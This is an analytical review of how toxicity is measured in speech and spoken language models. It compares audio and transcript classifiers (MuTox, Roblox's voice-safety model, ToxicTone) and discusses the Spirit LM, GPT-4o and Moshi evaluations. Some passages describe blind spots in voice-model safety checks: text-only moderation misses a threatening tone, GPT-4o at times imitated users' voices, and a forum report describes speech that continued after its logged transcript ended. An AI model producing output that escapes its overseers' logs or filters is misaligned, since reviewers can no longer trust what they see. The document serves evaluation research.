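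The selection also lowers Detoxify's AUC in one way, since many harmless English clips are in the dataset because Detoxify wrongly scored them as toxic. Its slightly lower score than ASR-MuTox is therefore weak evidence that it is the worse classifier in general. The English gap between MuTox on sound and MuTox on transcripts is harder to dismiss, at least for verbal toxicity. Bell and colleagues later had people correct transcripts of clips from this dataset, which helps separate the recogniser's errors from the classifier's.

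### How DeToxy and Roblox made their labels

Three years before the MuTox paper, *DeToxy* found that classifying sound directly worked better than classifying automatic transcripts. On its English test set, a wav2vec 2.0 model trained to classify the sound reached an F1 score of 0.877, averaged over the toxic and harmless classes. The best text classifier scored 0.744 on automatic transcripts, but 0.934 on correct, human-made ones.

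The recognisers in that study had word error rates between 27% and 43%. Classifying the sound worked better than classifying the automatic transcripts mainly because the transcripts were poor, and a better recogniser could have reversed the result with the same classifiers. DeToxy's three annotators used both the recording and the transcript, so they could take tone into account. But the team had first used a text classifier to discard whole collections of recordings in which it flagged fewer than 10% of utterances, so text influenced which speech got a label, as it did in MuTox.

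Roblox, a gaming platform, went further and took most of its labels from transcripts. It needed a fast classifier to moderate players' voice chat, and human labelling was too slow and expensive for thousands of hours of audio. Roblox's *Deploying ML for Voice Safety* (2024) describes how software splits the audio into chunks, a speech recogniser transcribes them, and the company's filter for written chat labels each transcript. The audio classifier then learns to predict those labels directly from the sound.

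If a player threatens someone in harmless words, the filter will probably label the clip harmless. The menacing voice is in the training audio, but the label teaches the classifier to treat the clip as acceptable. A classifier trained this way can run without transcription and may become robust to noise, but it will learn little about tone.

Liu, Nandwana and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multilingual Voice Toxicity Detection with Speech-Text Alignment*, tied Roblox's classifier even more closely to text. They trained it on about 4,080 hours of English voice chat labelled by the same kind of pipeline. The model had to predict the label and also produce an embedding of the sound that resembled a text encoder's embedding of the transcript. It needed the text encoder only during training.

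People had labelled the test set, so these results measure more than agreement with the text filter. Liu and colleagues report average precision, which summarises precision across levels of recall. Its mean over four categories rose from 58.2 to 62.8 with the extra training. They conclude that detecting toxicity in speech is essentially a matter of representing its meaning. The experiment is evidence that meaning is useful, but it can't show that tone is unimportant, because the training labels gave the model almost no way to learn about tone.

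The best model scored 95 for profanity but 41 for bullying. Profanity is easier partly because it makes up about 64% of the test audio. Rarity alone probably doesn't explain the low score for bullying, though, because racist speech is rarer in the test set and the model scored 77 on it. Bullying may depend more on tone, or on what the other players had said, which a single clip doesn't contain.

Roblox has since added human labels. *Launching More Languages for Our Open-Source Voice Safety Model* (Roblox, 2025) reports that the second version of the company's open model reached a recall of 59.1% on English voice chat at a false positive rate of 1%, up from 30.9% for the first version. For the third version, Roblox (2026) used 250,000 hours of machine-labelled audio and 29,000 hours labelled by people. It reports a recall of 61% at the same false positive rate, averaged across languages and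 weighted by how much players speak each one. ROOST, which distributes open safety tools, lists "disruptive audio" among the model's categories. This category depends at least partly on sound rather than words.

These figures look much better than MuTox's recall of 0.67 at a false positive rate of about 20%. But Roblox tests on its own voice chat, with its own rules, so they don't show which classifier would do better on a spoken language model's answers.

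### Newer classifiers

The best recent score on MuTox data comes from text. Alastruey and colleagues report that OmniTOX has a mean AUC of 0.86 across the 30 languages, compared with 0.80 for MuTox. About 90% of the improvement in overall AUC came from replacing SONAR with newer embeddings, and hardly any came from changes to the small network on top of them. Alastruey and colleagues describe OmniTOX as a classifier of sentences and give no separate result for sound.

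General-purpose audio models can also classify sound directly if an evaluator plays them a clip and asks whether it is toxic. *AHELM* tested 14 such models this way on MuTox clips. GPT-4o mini Audio was the most accurate, at 87.4%. The best transcript-based system, GPT-4o given transcripts from OpenAI's newer recogniser, reached 78.7%. On English clips, the best audio model scored 70% and the best transcript system 64%.

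This apparent reversal of the MuTox result depends on an average that a few clips could shift, because every language gets equal weight and some samples were tiny. The French scores are all multiples of one eighth and the Indonesian scores are all multiples of one fifth, which suggests samples of about eight and five clips. Accuracy is also a poor measure when most clips are harmless. If AHELM's English sample contained the same share of toxic clips as the MuTox test set, a system that always answered "no" would have scored 83%, higher than every model tested.

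Access to sound did not guarantee a better score either. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model on the benchmark overall, scored 73.5% on toxicity, below all three transcript systems. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Its experiments on other audio models indicate that these models retain information about the voice internally but do not use it, and that one of them, Ultravox, behaves almost exactly like a speech recogniser followed by a text model.

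Stronger evidence for sound comes from Mandarin. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ToxicTone*, collected about 52,000 clips and had at least four people label each one, including for angry, dismissive, sarcastic or threatening tone. They trained the same small network on several kinds of embedding and compared F1 scores for toxic clips:

| Input to the classifier | F1 |
|---|---|
| MuTox, without retraining | 29.4 |
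| ETOX, on transcripts | 50.5 |
| SONAR, from sound | 54.0 |
| SONAR, from transcripts | 57.5 |
| XLS-R, from sound | 60.9 |
| XLS-R from sound, SONAR from transcripts and an emotion encoder | 64.2 |

With SONAR, the classifier of transcripts did better than the classifier of sound, as it did for MuTox in English. With XLS-R, a speech model that keeps more acoustic detail, the classifier of sound did better than SONAR's classifier of transcripts. The weak result for sound in MuTox may therefore have had more to do with the encoder than with any limit on what a classifier can learn from audio. But the margin is only a few points, and the encoders differ in more than how much tone they keep.

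Luo and colleagues probably understate the value of sound, because they too used a text classifier to choose the clips. They kept only clips whose transcripts scored above 0.75, which reduced 770,000 candidates to 52,000. Ba and colleagues have since tested a direct audio classifier on clips that are toxic only in the voice.

A word list's performance can also depend heavily on the set-up. ETOX found 44% of the toxic Mandarin clips here but almost none of the 140 in the MuTox test set, possibly because the software split the Chinese transcripts into words differently.

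The best system in ToxicTone combined sound with transcripts, and *AudioGuard* (2026) does the same for audio safety more broadly. One classifier checks the sound for risks, and another checks the transcript. The developers turn the text classifier's written training examples into synthetic speech and transcribe them again, so that the classifier learns from the kind of mistakes a speech recogniser makes.

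## Spirit LM: a spoken language model compared with a cascade

Nguyen and colleagues used ASR-ETOX and MuTox to compare Spirit LM with a cascade built on nearly the same text model. Spirit LM's speech had a slightly lower rate of added toxicity than the cascade's according to ASR-ETOX, but a much higher rate according to MuTox. When the same models produced text instead of speech, their scores were almost equal on both metrics, so the disagreement is related to speech.

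### How Spirit LM learned to speak

Spirit LM starts from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Nguyen and colleagues added the 501 phonetic tokens to its vocabulary, along with markers that indicate whether text or speech comes next. They then continued training it to predict the next token. The encoder, HuBERT, produces 25 phonetic tokens per second of sound. The team merged consecutive repeats so that a long vowel doesn't fill the sequence with copies of one token.

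The training data contained 307 billion tokens of text, 458,000 hours of speech without transcripts, and 111,000 hours of speech with a transcript aligned word by word. Each kind made up a third of every training batch. The aligned recordings let the team switch between text and speech mid-sentence. For example, the model might get "the cat" as text, "sat on" as speech tokens, and "the mat" as text again. This forces it to connect the sound of a word with its spelling. On an easy version of a test of choosing the right ending for a spoken story, the model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 74.0% when it was trained without these mixed sentences.

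When Spirit LM continues a spoken prompt in speech, it generates phonetic tokens without first generating the answer as text. A decoder then turns the tokens into sound in one of four voices.

Spirit LM and the Llama 2 model in the cascade both continue a prompt rather than answer it like an assistant, and neither has had safety training. A finished voice product built on either model would therefore probably have a lower toxicity rate than the model itself.

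### The cascade

In the comparison system, a medium-sized Whisper model transcribes the spoken prompt, Llama 2 7B continues the text, and MMS converts the continuation to speech. Spirit LM began as the same Llama 2 model, so the comparison holds the text model roughly constant.

The underlying language model is only roughly constant because the extra training changed Spirit LM. It scores 36.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, compared with 46.2% for Llama 2. On a harder story test in speech, where guessing would score 50%, Spirit LM chose the right ending 61.0% of the time and the cascade 75.7%. Nguyen and colleagues think this may be because Whisper is very accurate and the test recordings are clean, so the cascade loses less of the content than Spirit LM's speech tokens do.

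Weaker comprehension could also affect toxicity, because HolisticBias prompts provoke a model by naming a group, and a model that misses the name has less to respond to. Nguyen and colleagues report that added toxicity had a similar distribution across demographic axes in text and speech, with gender and sexual orientation among the highest in both and ability and nationality among the lowest. If Spirit LM had often missed the group in spoken prompts, toxicity in its speech should have varied less across the axes.

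### The toxicity results

Nguyen and colleagues used HolisticBias sentences as prompts, written for the text test and synthesised as speech for the speech test. With ETOX, a continuation had added toxicity if it contained more listed words than the prompt. With MuTox, the continuation had to score more than 0.7 above the prompt. The table gives the percentage of continuations with added toxicity.

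| Prompt and output | Metric | Spirit LM Base | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text to text | ETOX | 1.19% | 1.22% |
| Text to text | MuTox | 2.69% | 2.63% |
| Speech to speech | ASR-ETOX | 1.06% | 1.17% |
| Speech to speech | MuTox | 3.75% | 2.70% |

For text to text, the cascade is just Llama 2, since there is nothing to transcribe or read aloud.

MuTox seems to have scored the audio directly in the last row, though Nguyen and colleagues don't say so outright. They write that it can take speech without a recogniser, and they add "ASR" to the name of ETOX when it runs on transcripts but don't add it to MuTox. They also say they followed *Seamless*, whose team ran MuTox directly on the source and output audio. The Seamless team used a threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.7, so the two papers' percentages aren't comparable.

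The cascade is a useful control because the same model produces its spoken and written answers. Moving from text to speech lowered its ETOX rate by 0.05 points and raised its MuTox rate by 0.07 points, so adding a recogniser, a synthesiser and a second recogniser for scoring hardly affected the result. Something about Spirit LM's speech had a larger effect, lowering its ETOX rate by 0.13 points and raising its MuTox rate by 1.06 points, or more than a third.

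The last two rows differ in both detector and input. One applies a word list to a transcript, and the other applies a trained network to sound, so either difference could explain a disagreement between them. Running MuTox on the Whisper transcripts of the same answers would help to separate the two, and it would take little extra work because ASR-ETOX already requires the transcripts. If the gap between the systems remained, the words would be the likely cause. If it disappeared, the cause would probably be something in the sound, or words that Whisper had got wrong.

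### Why MuTox scores Spirit LM's speech higher

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the speech in the training data may contain more toxic material. They give no figure for its toxicity, but the idea is plausible. Spirit LM learned to continue speech partly from hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings that were not in Llama 2's training data. It could have learned toxic patterns from them that appear mainly in its speech, which would explain why its text is no more toxic than Llama 2's.

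But ASR-ETOX should then have risen as well. In the *Seamless* tests, MuTox found only 18% of toxic English clips when it scored the sound directly, at a threshold that gave it the same precision as the word list. If it found a similar share here, and the whole gap of 1.05 points were real, Spirit LM would be giving almost six more toxic answers per hundred prompts than the cascade. The word list found 31% of the toxic clips in the same tests. Six more toxic answers should therefore have raised the ASR-ETOX rate by nearly two points, but Spirit LM's rate was 0.11 points lower than the cascade's.

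This calculation is rough because it ignores false positives and MuTox's recall under the 0.7 rule is unknown. But even at 50% recall, ASR-ETOX should have risen by about 0.65 points. So either the extra toxic output contains few listed words, or many of MuTox's extra flags are wrong.

A model can demean a group without using any word on ETOX's list, and ETOX is poor at detecting hate speech and threats. But if Spirit LM did this in general, MuTox should have detected it in the written continuations too, where the systems differed by only 0.06 points. The explanation therefore works only if Spirit LM produces such remarks mainly in speech.

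False positives could also explain the gap. If the two systems' output were equally toxic but MuTox's false positive rate were one point higher on Spirit LM's voice than on the cascade's, Spirit LM's score would be about one point higher, by the formula for the observed rate. A one-point difference is small for a classifier whose AUC on English speech was only 0.64 in the *Seamless* tests.

The *Seamless* results give some reason to suspect such a shift. On HolisticBias, MuTox flagged 2.84% of the text translations and 3.46% of the spoken translations from the second version of SeamlessM4T. For the first version, the rates were 3.12% and 3.88%. SeamlessM4T builds its speech from its own text translation, so the words should be mostly the same, yet the rate was more than a fifth higher for speech in both versions. Like Spirit LM, SeamlessM4T generates discrete speech units and then decodes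 them into sound.

Speech made in this way can have audible faults. When people rated spoken translations into English for *SeamlessM4T*, at least one rater reported audio problems in 206 of the model's outputs, compared with 22 from the comparison cascade, which used a conventional synthesiser. MuTox's encoder could place a distorted sentence near the wrong meaning, and the small network on top would then score that meaning instead of what was said.

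There are reasons to doubt that this explains everything. SeamlessM4T's translations were in other languages, where MuTox behaves differently. The 0.7 rule counts only large jumps in the score, so distortion that merely made MuTox uncertain would not count. And random distortion should affect all prompts about equally, while Nguyen and colleagues found toxicity concentrated in much the same demographic groups whichever metric they used. This last reason is weaker than it looks, because toxicity classifiers can also react to the mere mention of a minority. A harmless continuation that goes on talking about gay people could be falsely flagged in the very category where real toxicity is most common.

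A direct test would be to convert the cascade's spoken answers into Spirit LM's phonetic tokens and decode them back into speech with Spirit LM's decoder. The words would stay almost the same, but both systems would have the same kind of voice. If the cascade's MuTox rate then rose from 2.70% toward 3.75%, the difference in voice would explain much of the gap.

### Why ASR-ETOX scores it lower

Whisper may simply transcribe Spirit LM's speech less accurately than the cascade's synthesised speech. Nguyen and colleagues did not report a word error rate for the answers scored for toxicity, but two of their other experiments give some indication.

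In one test, Spirit LM received ten written sentences paired with spoken versions, then a new sentence to read aloud. Whisper transcribed the resulting speech. The character error rate was 45.5% for Spirit LM and 4.0% for the cascade, on sentences from clean audiobook recordings.

The 45.5% error rate counts both cases where Spirit LM mumbles the right sentence and cases where it clearly speaks the wrong one. Nguyen and colleagues also trained a variant of Spirit LM with additional pairs of matching text and speech, and its error rate was only 6.7%, so the phonetic tokens can produce speech that Whisper transcribes quite well. Most of the 45.5% therefore probably comes from the model speaking the wrong sentence because it hasn't learned to read aloud on request, which the toxicity test doesn't require. The figure doesn't show that Whisper misses nearly half of what Spirit LM pronounces.

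The other experiment comes closer to measuring articulation. The team converted human recordings to phonetic tokens and decoded them back into sound, without using the language model to generate anything. On a difficult set of audiobook recordings, the word error rate rose from 3.55% for the original audio to 11.66% for the decoded version, so the tokens and the decoder added about eight errors per hundred words.

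An effect of this size could nearly account for the ASR-ETOX result. Spirit LM's rate is about 9% lower than the cascade's in relative terms. If Whisper missed 9% more of the listed words in Spirit LM's speech than in the cascade's, the two systems would actually be saying those words at the same rate. This explanation assumes Whisper misses toxic words about as often as other words, which may not be true.

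Differences in length may also contribute, since a longer continuation has more chances to contain a listed word. In a separate test of sentiment, Nguyen and colleagues limited spoken continuations to 300 speech tokens and written ones to 50 text tokens, which may not allow the same number of words. Spoken output may also lose words at the end. The SeamlessM4T team looked at 25 translations whose text had received the top rating but whose speech had scored much lower, and in half of them the speech stopped before the sentence was finished. If the missing part contained an insult, the listener would never hear it, so a lower toxicity score would be correct but would be little evidence that the model is safer.

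Poor articulation can't explain the MuTox gap in the same way, because unclear speech should, if anything, make insults harder for MuTox to detect. The two results may therefore have different causes. Whisper may fail to transcribe some of Spirit LM's toxic words, while MuTox may be reacting to something in Spirit LM's voice.

### How many prompts the comparison needs

Some of these gaps could also be chance. Suppose each system answers n prompts, the answers are independent, and the true rates are both close to p. A standard test at the 95% level will detect an observed gap of d if n is at least

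n = 2 × 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

The required number grows with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap means four times as many prompts.

| Comparison | Average rate | Gap in points | Prompts needed per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, ETOX | 1.2% | 0.03 | about 1,000,000 |
| Text, MuTox | 2.7% | 0.06 | about 550,000 |
| Speech, ASR-ETOX | 1.1% | 0.11 | about 70,000 |
| Speech, MuTox | 3.2% | 1.05 | about 2,200 |

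With these numbers of prompts, a gap of exactly the observed size would barely pass the test. A new study would need about twice as many prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size.

Nguyen and colleagues write that they used HolisticBias, which they describe as containing over 472,000 sentences, as prompts. They don't mention taking a sample or give the number of prompts. If they used the whole dataset, both speech gaps would easily pass the test, but neither text gap would. If they used a sample of 10,000, only the MuTox gap in speech would pass.

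The assumption of independence is also wrong, for two reasons that have opposite effects on precision. One is that both systems received the same prompts, which makes the comparison more precise. A prompt that triggers toxicity in both systems, or in neither, doesn't help show which is worse, so the appropriate test, McNemar's, uses only the prompts on which they differ. If 0.5% of all prompts triggered a listed word in both systems, the number of prompts needed for the ASR-ETOX comparison would fall from 70,000 to about 39,000. Nguyen and colleagues report only totals, so readers can't do this calculation with the real overlap.

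On the other hand, HolisticBias repeats each descriptor in about 780 sentences, so a single descriptor that provokes Spirit LM but not the cascade can count hundreds of times. Survey statisticians handle this by dividing the sample size by a "design effect":

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of sentences per descriptor, and ρ measures how similar the difference between the systems is across sentences with the same descriptor. With the full dataset and no overlap in flagged prompts, a ρ of only about 0.007 would make the ASR-ETOX gap statistically insignificant. For the MuTox gap in speech, ρ would have to be about 0.28.

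So the ASR-ETOX result is best treated as a tie. The MuTox result is very unlikely to be a sampling accident, unless there were few prompts or a few descriptors produced most of the gap. But a larger sample would not rule out the false flags discussed above, because if Spirit LM's voice affects MuTox's scores, it will do so at any sample size.

### The version that can sound angry

Nguyen and colleagues tested toxicity only in the Base version of Spirit LM, which has no pitch or style tokens, so vocal toxicity is an unlikely explanation for the high MuTox score. When they passed expressive recordings through the Base tokens and decoder, a classifier recognised the speaking style in 20.4% of the results, compared with 65.2% of the original recordings. With the Expressive version, it recognised the style in 41.4%.

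The sentiment test shows a similar difference. The team played each model a happy, sad, angry or neutral voice and checked whether the sentiment of the spoken continuation matched. The Base version matched 33% of the time, the same as random guessing among three classes. The cascade also scored 33%, because transcription removes the tone before the prompt reaches Llama 2. The Expressive version scored 54%.

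Expressive is therefore the version that might answer an angry speaker angrily, and a transcript would miss the most in its output. Its rate of verbal toxicity could also differ, because angry voices may prompt angrier words and because the extra tokens somewhat weaken its language skills. It scored 56.9% on the harder story test, compared with 61.0% for Base. The published toxicity figures don't cover any of this, and the paper left toxic sarcasm to future work.

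### Matching the text model

Spirit LM and Llama 2 share a text model, which strengthens the comparison between them. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, a 2026 study by Jayadev Billa, shows why this matters. Billa compared cascades that used Whisper with four models that take in speech and answer in text. The experiments tested how well the systems understood spoken input. Billa did not measure the toxicity of their output, so the study can improve the design of a toxicity comparison but can't predict its result.

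Qwen2-Audio contains the text model Qwen2-7B. If its answers differ from those of a cascade of Whisper and the newer Qwen2.5-7B, the cause could be the way Qwen2-Audio handles sound or a difference between the two text models. To rule out the second cause, Billa built a separate cascade for each of the three open models, with the same text model inside. The text model in Gemini 2.0 Flash isn't available separately, so he had to use a cascade with a different one.

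Billa's hypothesis is that the two kinds of system should behave alike whenever the transcript contains everything the task requires. He defines the "acoustic surplus" of a task as

ΔI = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

where A is the audio, T is the transcript and Y is the correct answer. I stands for mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the surplus is close to zero, hearing the audio gives no advantage over reading the transcript. In these terms, verbal toxicity has almost no acoustic surplus if the transcript is correct, while vocal toxicity consists of nothing else.

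Two systems can have the same accuracy and still get different questions right, so Billa compared their answers one by one. He measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means the systems always give the same answer, and 0 means they agree no more often than chance. When Ultravox sorted news stories by topic, its kappa with the matched cascade was 0.93. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. In 81% of these shared errors the transcription was correct, so the mistake came from the text model.

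On commonsense questions, the agreement (kappa) between Ultravox and a cascade was 0.65 when the cascade used a different text model from Ultravox and 0.78 when it used the same one. An evaluator who ran only the first comparison would attribute too much of the difference between the systems to how Ultravox processes speech. Mismatched text models could distort a toxicity comparison in the same way, because these models differ in how often they produce insults.

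Matching the text model didn't make every pair of systems agree. On tasks where the transcript should be enough, Qwen2-Audio's kappa with its matched cascade ranged from 0.54 to 0.85. On judging whether a film review was positive, matching lowered kappa from 0.62 to 0.54. Two systems with the same text model can still behave quite differently, especially after one has been trained further on speech. Spirit LM also had further speech training, but the text-to-text rows of the toxicity table show that this didn't noticeably change how toxic the model is in writing.

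Billa also tested emotion and sarcasm, where tone of voice should help. Even there, the open speech models mostly did worse than the strongest cascade, although one beat it by one point on sarcasm. Gemini scored 68.1% on sarcasm, compared with the cascade's 60.0%.

Test conditions can matter as much as the text model. When Billa added background voices as loud as the speaker, the strongest cascade's scores fell by 0.5 to 4.2 percentage points on tasks where the transcript should be enough. The speech models' scores fell by 3.9 to 12.7 points on film reviews and commonsense questions. On film reviews, Gemini scored two points higher than the cascade in clean audio but 5.6 points lower with the added voices.

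That result may depend on the task and on how the speech model was trained. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) compares Qwen2.5-Omni-3B with a cascade of Whisper and a text model of similar size on spoken commands, with and without noise. In some examples, Whisper garbled an important word but the speech model still interpreted the command correctly. In another, the speech model replaced "rap" with "rock" but got the rest of the command right. These are selected examples, so they don't show which system is better overall. Substitutions like this would matter for HolisticBias prompts, which often differ by a single descriptor, because a system that replaced one group with another would be responding to a different prompt. The synthesised prompts contain no background noise, so the Spirit LM results don't show how either system would behave in a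 noisy room.

Synthesised prompts can also distort a comparison in less obvious ways. *GSLM2* (2026), which presents a newer spoken language model, tested a text model on both the correct text of a spoken grammar test and Whisper's transcripts of it. The text model scored higher on the transcripts, even though they contained errors, partly because the synthesiser that read out the test sentences left artefacts in the audio.

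*GSLM2* also matched the training data of the two systems, which the Spirit LM paper did not. It used Whisper to transcribe speech, trained a text model on the transcripts, and compared this cascade with a model trained directly on speech. The speech model did substantially better on language tasks such as telling real words from invented ones. In the Spirit LM paper, the cascade did better on the same kind of task, but its text model had learned from far more text than any speech dataset contains.

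They did not test toxicity, but their design could be used to test whether Nguyen and colleagues are right about the training data. This would mean transcribing the speech that Spirit LM learned from, continuing to train Llama 2 on the transcripts, and putting the resulting model in the cascade. If toxic speech in the data is the cause, the new cascade's MuTox rate should rise toward Spirit LM's, even with MMS still generating the speech. If the rate stays near 2.70%, the words in the training data would be a less likely cause, and the next step would be to check how the decoder affects MuTox scores.

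## GPT-4o and later voice products: safety scores taken from the text of spoken answers

Spirit LM was a research model without safety training, but OpenAI had trained GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, to refuse harmful requests. Its testers therefore mainly wanted to know whether GPT-4o would refuse in speech as it did in writing. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's safety report on the model, gives the results. GPT-4o is a single neural network that handles text, images and sound, but OpenAI graded its spoken answers as text.

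### From written tests to spoken ones

OpenAI already had safety tests for written chat, including a classifier to grade the answers. It reused them in three steps:

1. A speech synthesiser, such as the company's own Voice Engine, read the written prompts aloud.
2. GPT-4o answered in speech.
3. A rule-based text classifier graded a transcript of the answer.

OpenAI always scored "only the textual content" of GPT-4o's answers unless the sound itself was at issue, as in tests of whether the model imitates someone's voice. OpenAI doesn't explain how it got the transcripts. Speech recognition software could have made them from the audio, or GPT-4o could have written them itself, since it can generate text and sound together.

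OpenAI acknowledges several limits of the method. The synthesiser can misread a prompt, especially one with equations or code, and this may cause a bad answer. Synthetic prompts also lack much of the variety of real speech, such as emotional intonation, background noise and people talking over each other. And the model's audio can contain things that its text doesn't, such as sound effects or an unexpected voice.

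To test whether the speaker's voice affected safety, OpenAI synthesised prompts in three of its standard voices and in 27 English voices based on people from a wide range of countries. The model behaved about equally safely with all of them. OpenAI also saw anecdotal evidence that the model was less safe when the audio quality was poor, when there was background noise or echoes, and when it was interrupted while speaking. Tests with clean synthetic prompts may therefore overstate how safe the model is on a bad phone line.

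### What the GPT-4o scores show

OpenAI reports two measures. "Not unsafe" is the share of answers that the classifier did not label unsafe. "Not over-refuse" is the share of harmless requests that the model did not refuse. The second measure is needed because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first. The system card gives overall results in its main text and again in an appendix, which also covers six severe categories.

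| Measure | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Not unsafe, main results | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Not over-refuse, main results | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Not unsafe, appendix | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Not over-refuse, appendix | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Not unsafe: sexual content involving minors | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Not unsafe: illegal sexual content | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Not unsafe: extremist propaganda | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Not unsafe: violent illicit activity | 1.00 | 1.00 |
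| Not unsafe: non-violent illicit activity | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Not unsafe: self-harm instructions | 1.00 | 1.00 |

OpenAI reports two sets of overall results that don't match, and it doesn't explain why. In the main results, 5% of written answers and 7% of spoken ones were unsafe. In the appendix, almost no answers were unsafe, and speech was slightly safer than text. The two sets may come from different prompts or different versions of the model.

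The differences between text and speech are also too small to interpret without knowing how many prompts OpenAI used. By the formula used above for Spirit LM, a difference between rates of 5% and 7% would need about 1,100 prompts in each mode to be statistically significant. So the scores don't show whether GPT-4o is slightly more or less safe when it speaks. But they are good evidence for OpenAI's main conclusion, that refusals carry over from text to speech, because the audio scores would have been far lower if the safety training had worked only in writing.

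Transcript scoring is well suited to this question. Instructions for a crime usually take several sentences, as do refusals, so the classifier still has enough text to judge if the recogniser gets a few words wrong. But a single recognition error can remove an insult from the transcript.

These results can't be read as toxicity rates. None of the six categories covers insults, slurs or harassment, although the overall figures may include some. The results also leave out vocal toxicity, such as a refusal spoken in a mocking tone.

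### Erotic and violent speech

OpenAI writes that erotic or violent speech "may be more evocative or harmful" than the same material in text, so it decided to restrict such speech. It transcribes the user's request, runs its existing text moderation model on the transcript, and blocks the answer if the request contains erotic or violent language.

The restriction exists partly because of how speech sounds, but the check uses only the words of the request. This makes some sense, because if the model never performs an erotic scene, its delivery doesn't matter. But the check won't catch cases where the model answers a harmless request in a sexual or threatening voice. OpenAI has another filter that transcribes both requests and answers and blocks certain high-severity categories. It would miss these cases too, because the words of the answer are also harmless.

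A text classifier also gives a violent passage the same score whether the user reads it or hears it. If OpenAI is right that hearing it is worse, the threshold for speech should be stricter, and someone would have to measure how much stricter. OpenAI did use human listeners to study political persuasion, in a survey of more than 3,800 people which found that GPT-4o's audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as clips recorded by humans. A similar experiment could give an abusive passage to one group as text and to another as speech, then compare how harmful each group found it.

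OpenAI did build a classifier that works on sound, but for a different risk. During testing, GPT-4o occasionally imitated the user's voice. The classifier compares the model's voice with the approved one as it speaks and cuts the answer off if they don't match. On English conversations it had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 1.0. A product can therefore check sound in real time, but a cruel tone is harder to detect because there is no reference recording to compare it with, and whether a tone is cruel often depends on the words and the situation.

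### Text that a model writes while it speaks

Some spoken language models write text alongside their speech, which lets evaluators avoid speech recognition. One is Moshi, from the research lab Kyutai, which can listen and talk at the same time. According to *Moshi* (2024), the model generates speech at 12.5 steps per second, and at each step it predicts a text token and then eight audio tokens for its own voice. One audio token mainly carries what the voice is pronouncing, and the other seven add acoustic detail.

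Moshi's text stream contains each word as Moshi starts to say it, then mostly padding until the next word begins. Padding makes up about 65% of the text tokens in English conversation. The text token comes first at each step, so it influences the sound that follows. Kyutai's researchers call this stream the "Inner Monologue" and found that it was among the design choices that most improved speech quality.

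A text stream can look just like a speech recogniser's transcript, but the two can be wrong in different ways. A recogniser works from the finished audio and can get words wrong. The text stream is closer to a plan for the audio, so it contains no recognition errors, but the spoken answer may not match it exactly.

One experiment gives a rough idea of how closely Moshi's speech follows its text. A version of the model trained as a speech synthesiser, with the text running two seconds ahead of the sound, read audiobook sentences aloud with a word error rate of 4.7%. That figure includes any mistakes by the recogniser that scored it. In conversation, Moshi's text doesn't have that two-second lead, so the speech could follow it less closely.

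Speech recognition can also affect a text stream indirectly. Moshi learned to write its text from Whisper's transcripts of the training recordings, so if Whisper regularly left out a swear word, Moshi could have learned to say the word without writing it. This is only a possibility, but researchers could test it by having people transcribe Moshi's speech and comparing those transcripts with the text stream.

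Sound can also appear when the text stream is empty. While compressing the model to run on smaller computers, the Kyutai team looked for stretches of about five seconds in which the text contained only padding but the audio tokens were too varied to be silence. They classed these as background noise, and found it in up to 5.9% of stretches when the model's weights were compressed to 3 bits. The uncompressed model had far fewer faults, and 95.8% of its stretches had none of any kind. Background noise isn't toxic, but a wordless sexual or threatening sound could also be missing from the text stream.

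### How Kyutai tested Moshi for toxicity

The *Moshi* paper scores only the text Moshi produced. It notes that irony and tone also carry meaning, but limits the analysis to text to compare Moshi with text models. The benchmark is ALERT, which covers 32 categories of harmful content and gives safer models higher scores. Moshi scored 83.05 overall, eighth among eleven models. Llama 2 was the safest, at 99.98, and Alpaca the least safe, at 62.13.

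The paper calls this a toxicity analysis, but most of the categories concern drugs, weapons, crime and self-harm. The choice of categories affects how Moshi compares with other models, such as the text model Mistral.

| ALERT category | Moshi | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 83.05 | 75.45 |
| Hate: religion | 82.73 | 97.06 |
| Hate: women | 86.36 | 90.68 |
| Sexual harassment | 81.46 | 83.81 |
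| Kidnapping | 75.12 | 26.86 |
| Theft | 74.98 | 35.93 |
| Cannabis | 62.95 | 32.66 |

Moshi has a higher overall safety score than Mistral, largely because it scores much higher on crime and drugs. But Mistral scores higher in six of the eight hate categories and on sexual harassment, the categories closest to what most speech researchers call toxicity. Someone looking for the less abusive model could easily choose the wrong one from the overall score.

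The comparison also can't show how speech training affected Moshi's safety. Moshi started from a text model called Helium, which isn't in the results table. The text models in the table lack speech, but they also differ from Moshi in their training data and safety training.

Scoring only the text matters more for Moshi than it did for the Base version of Spirit LM, because the researchers fine-tuned Moshi on 92 speaking styles that users could ask for, including "angry", "disgusted", "sarcastic" and "drill sergeant". They also trained it on conversations in which it refuses unethical or sexual requests. The ALERT scores give some indication of how well the refusals work, but they don't measure whether Moshi uses its angry or sarcastic voice to demean someone.

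### When the text leaves out what the user heard

In 2026 a user of OpenAI's developer forum described a spoken answer that continued after its transcript had stopped. According to the post, titled *Bug Report*, a voice assistant built on GPT-Realtime-2 was helping a customer in Germany choose a device protection plan. It listed six plans correctly, then started talking about cancelling a subscription and gave an expiry date that nobody had mentioned. The logged transcript ended with the word "I", just before the answer went wrong, and there was no error message.

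The user saw this two or three times in about two weeks of testing. This is one person's account, and the post doesn't establish how the system produces its transcripts or how common the fault is. None of the unlogged speech was toxic, but an evaluator who scored only the log would have seen a normal answer even if the missing speech had contained an insult.

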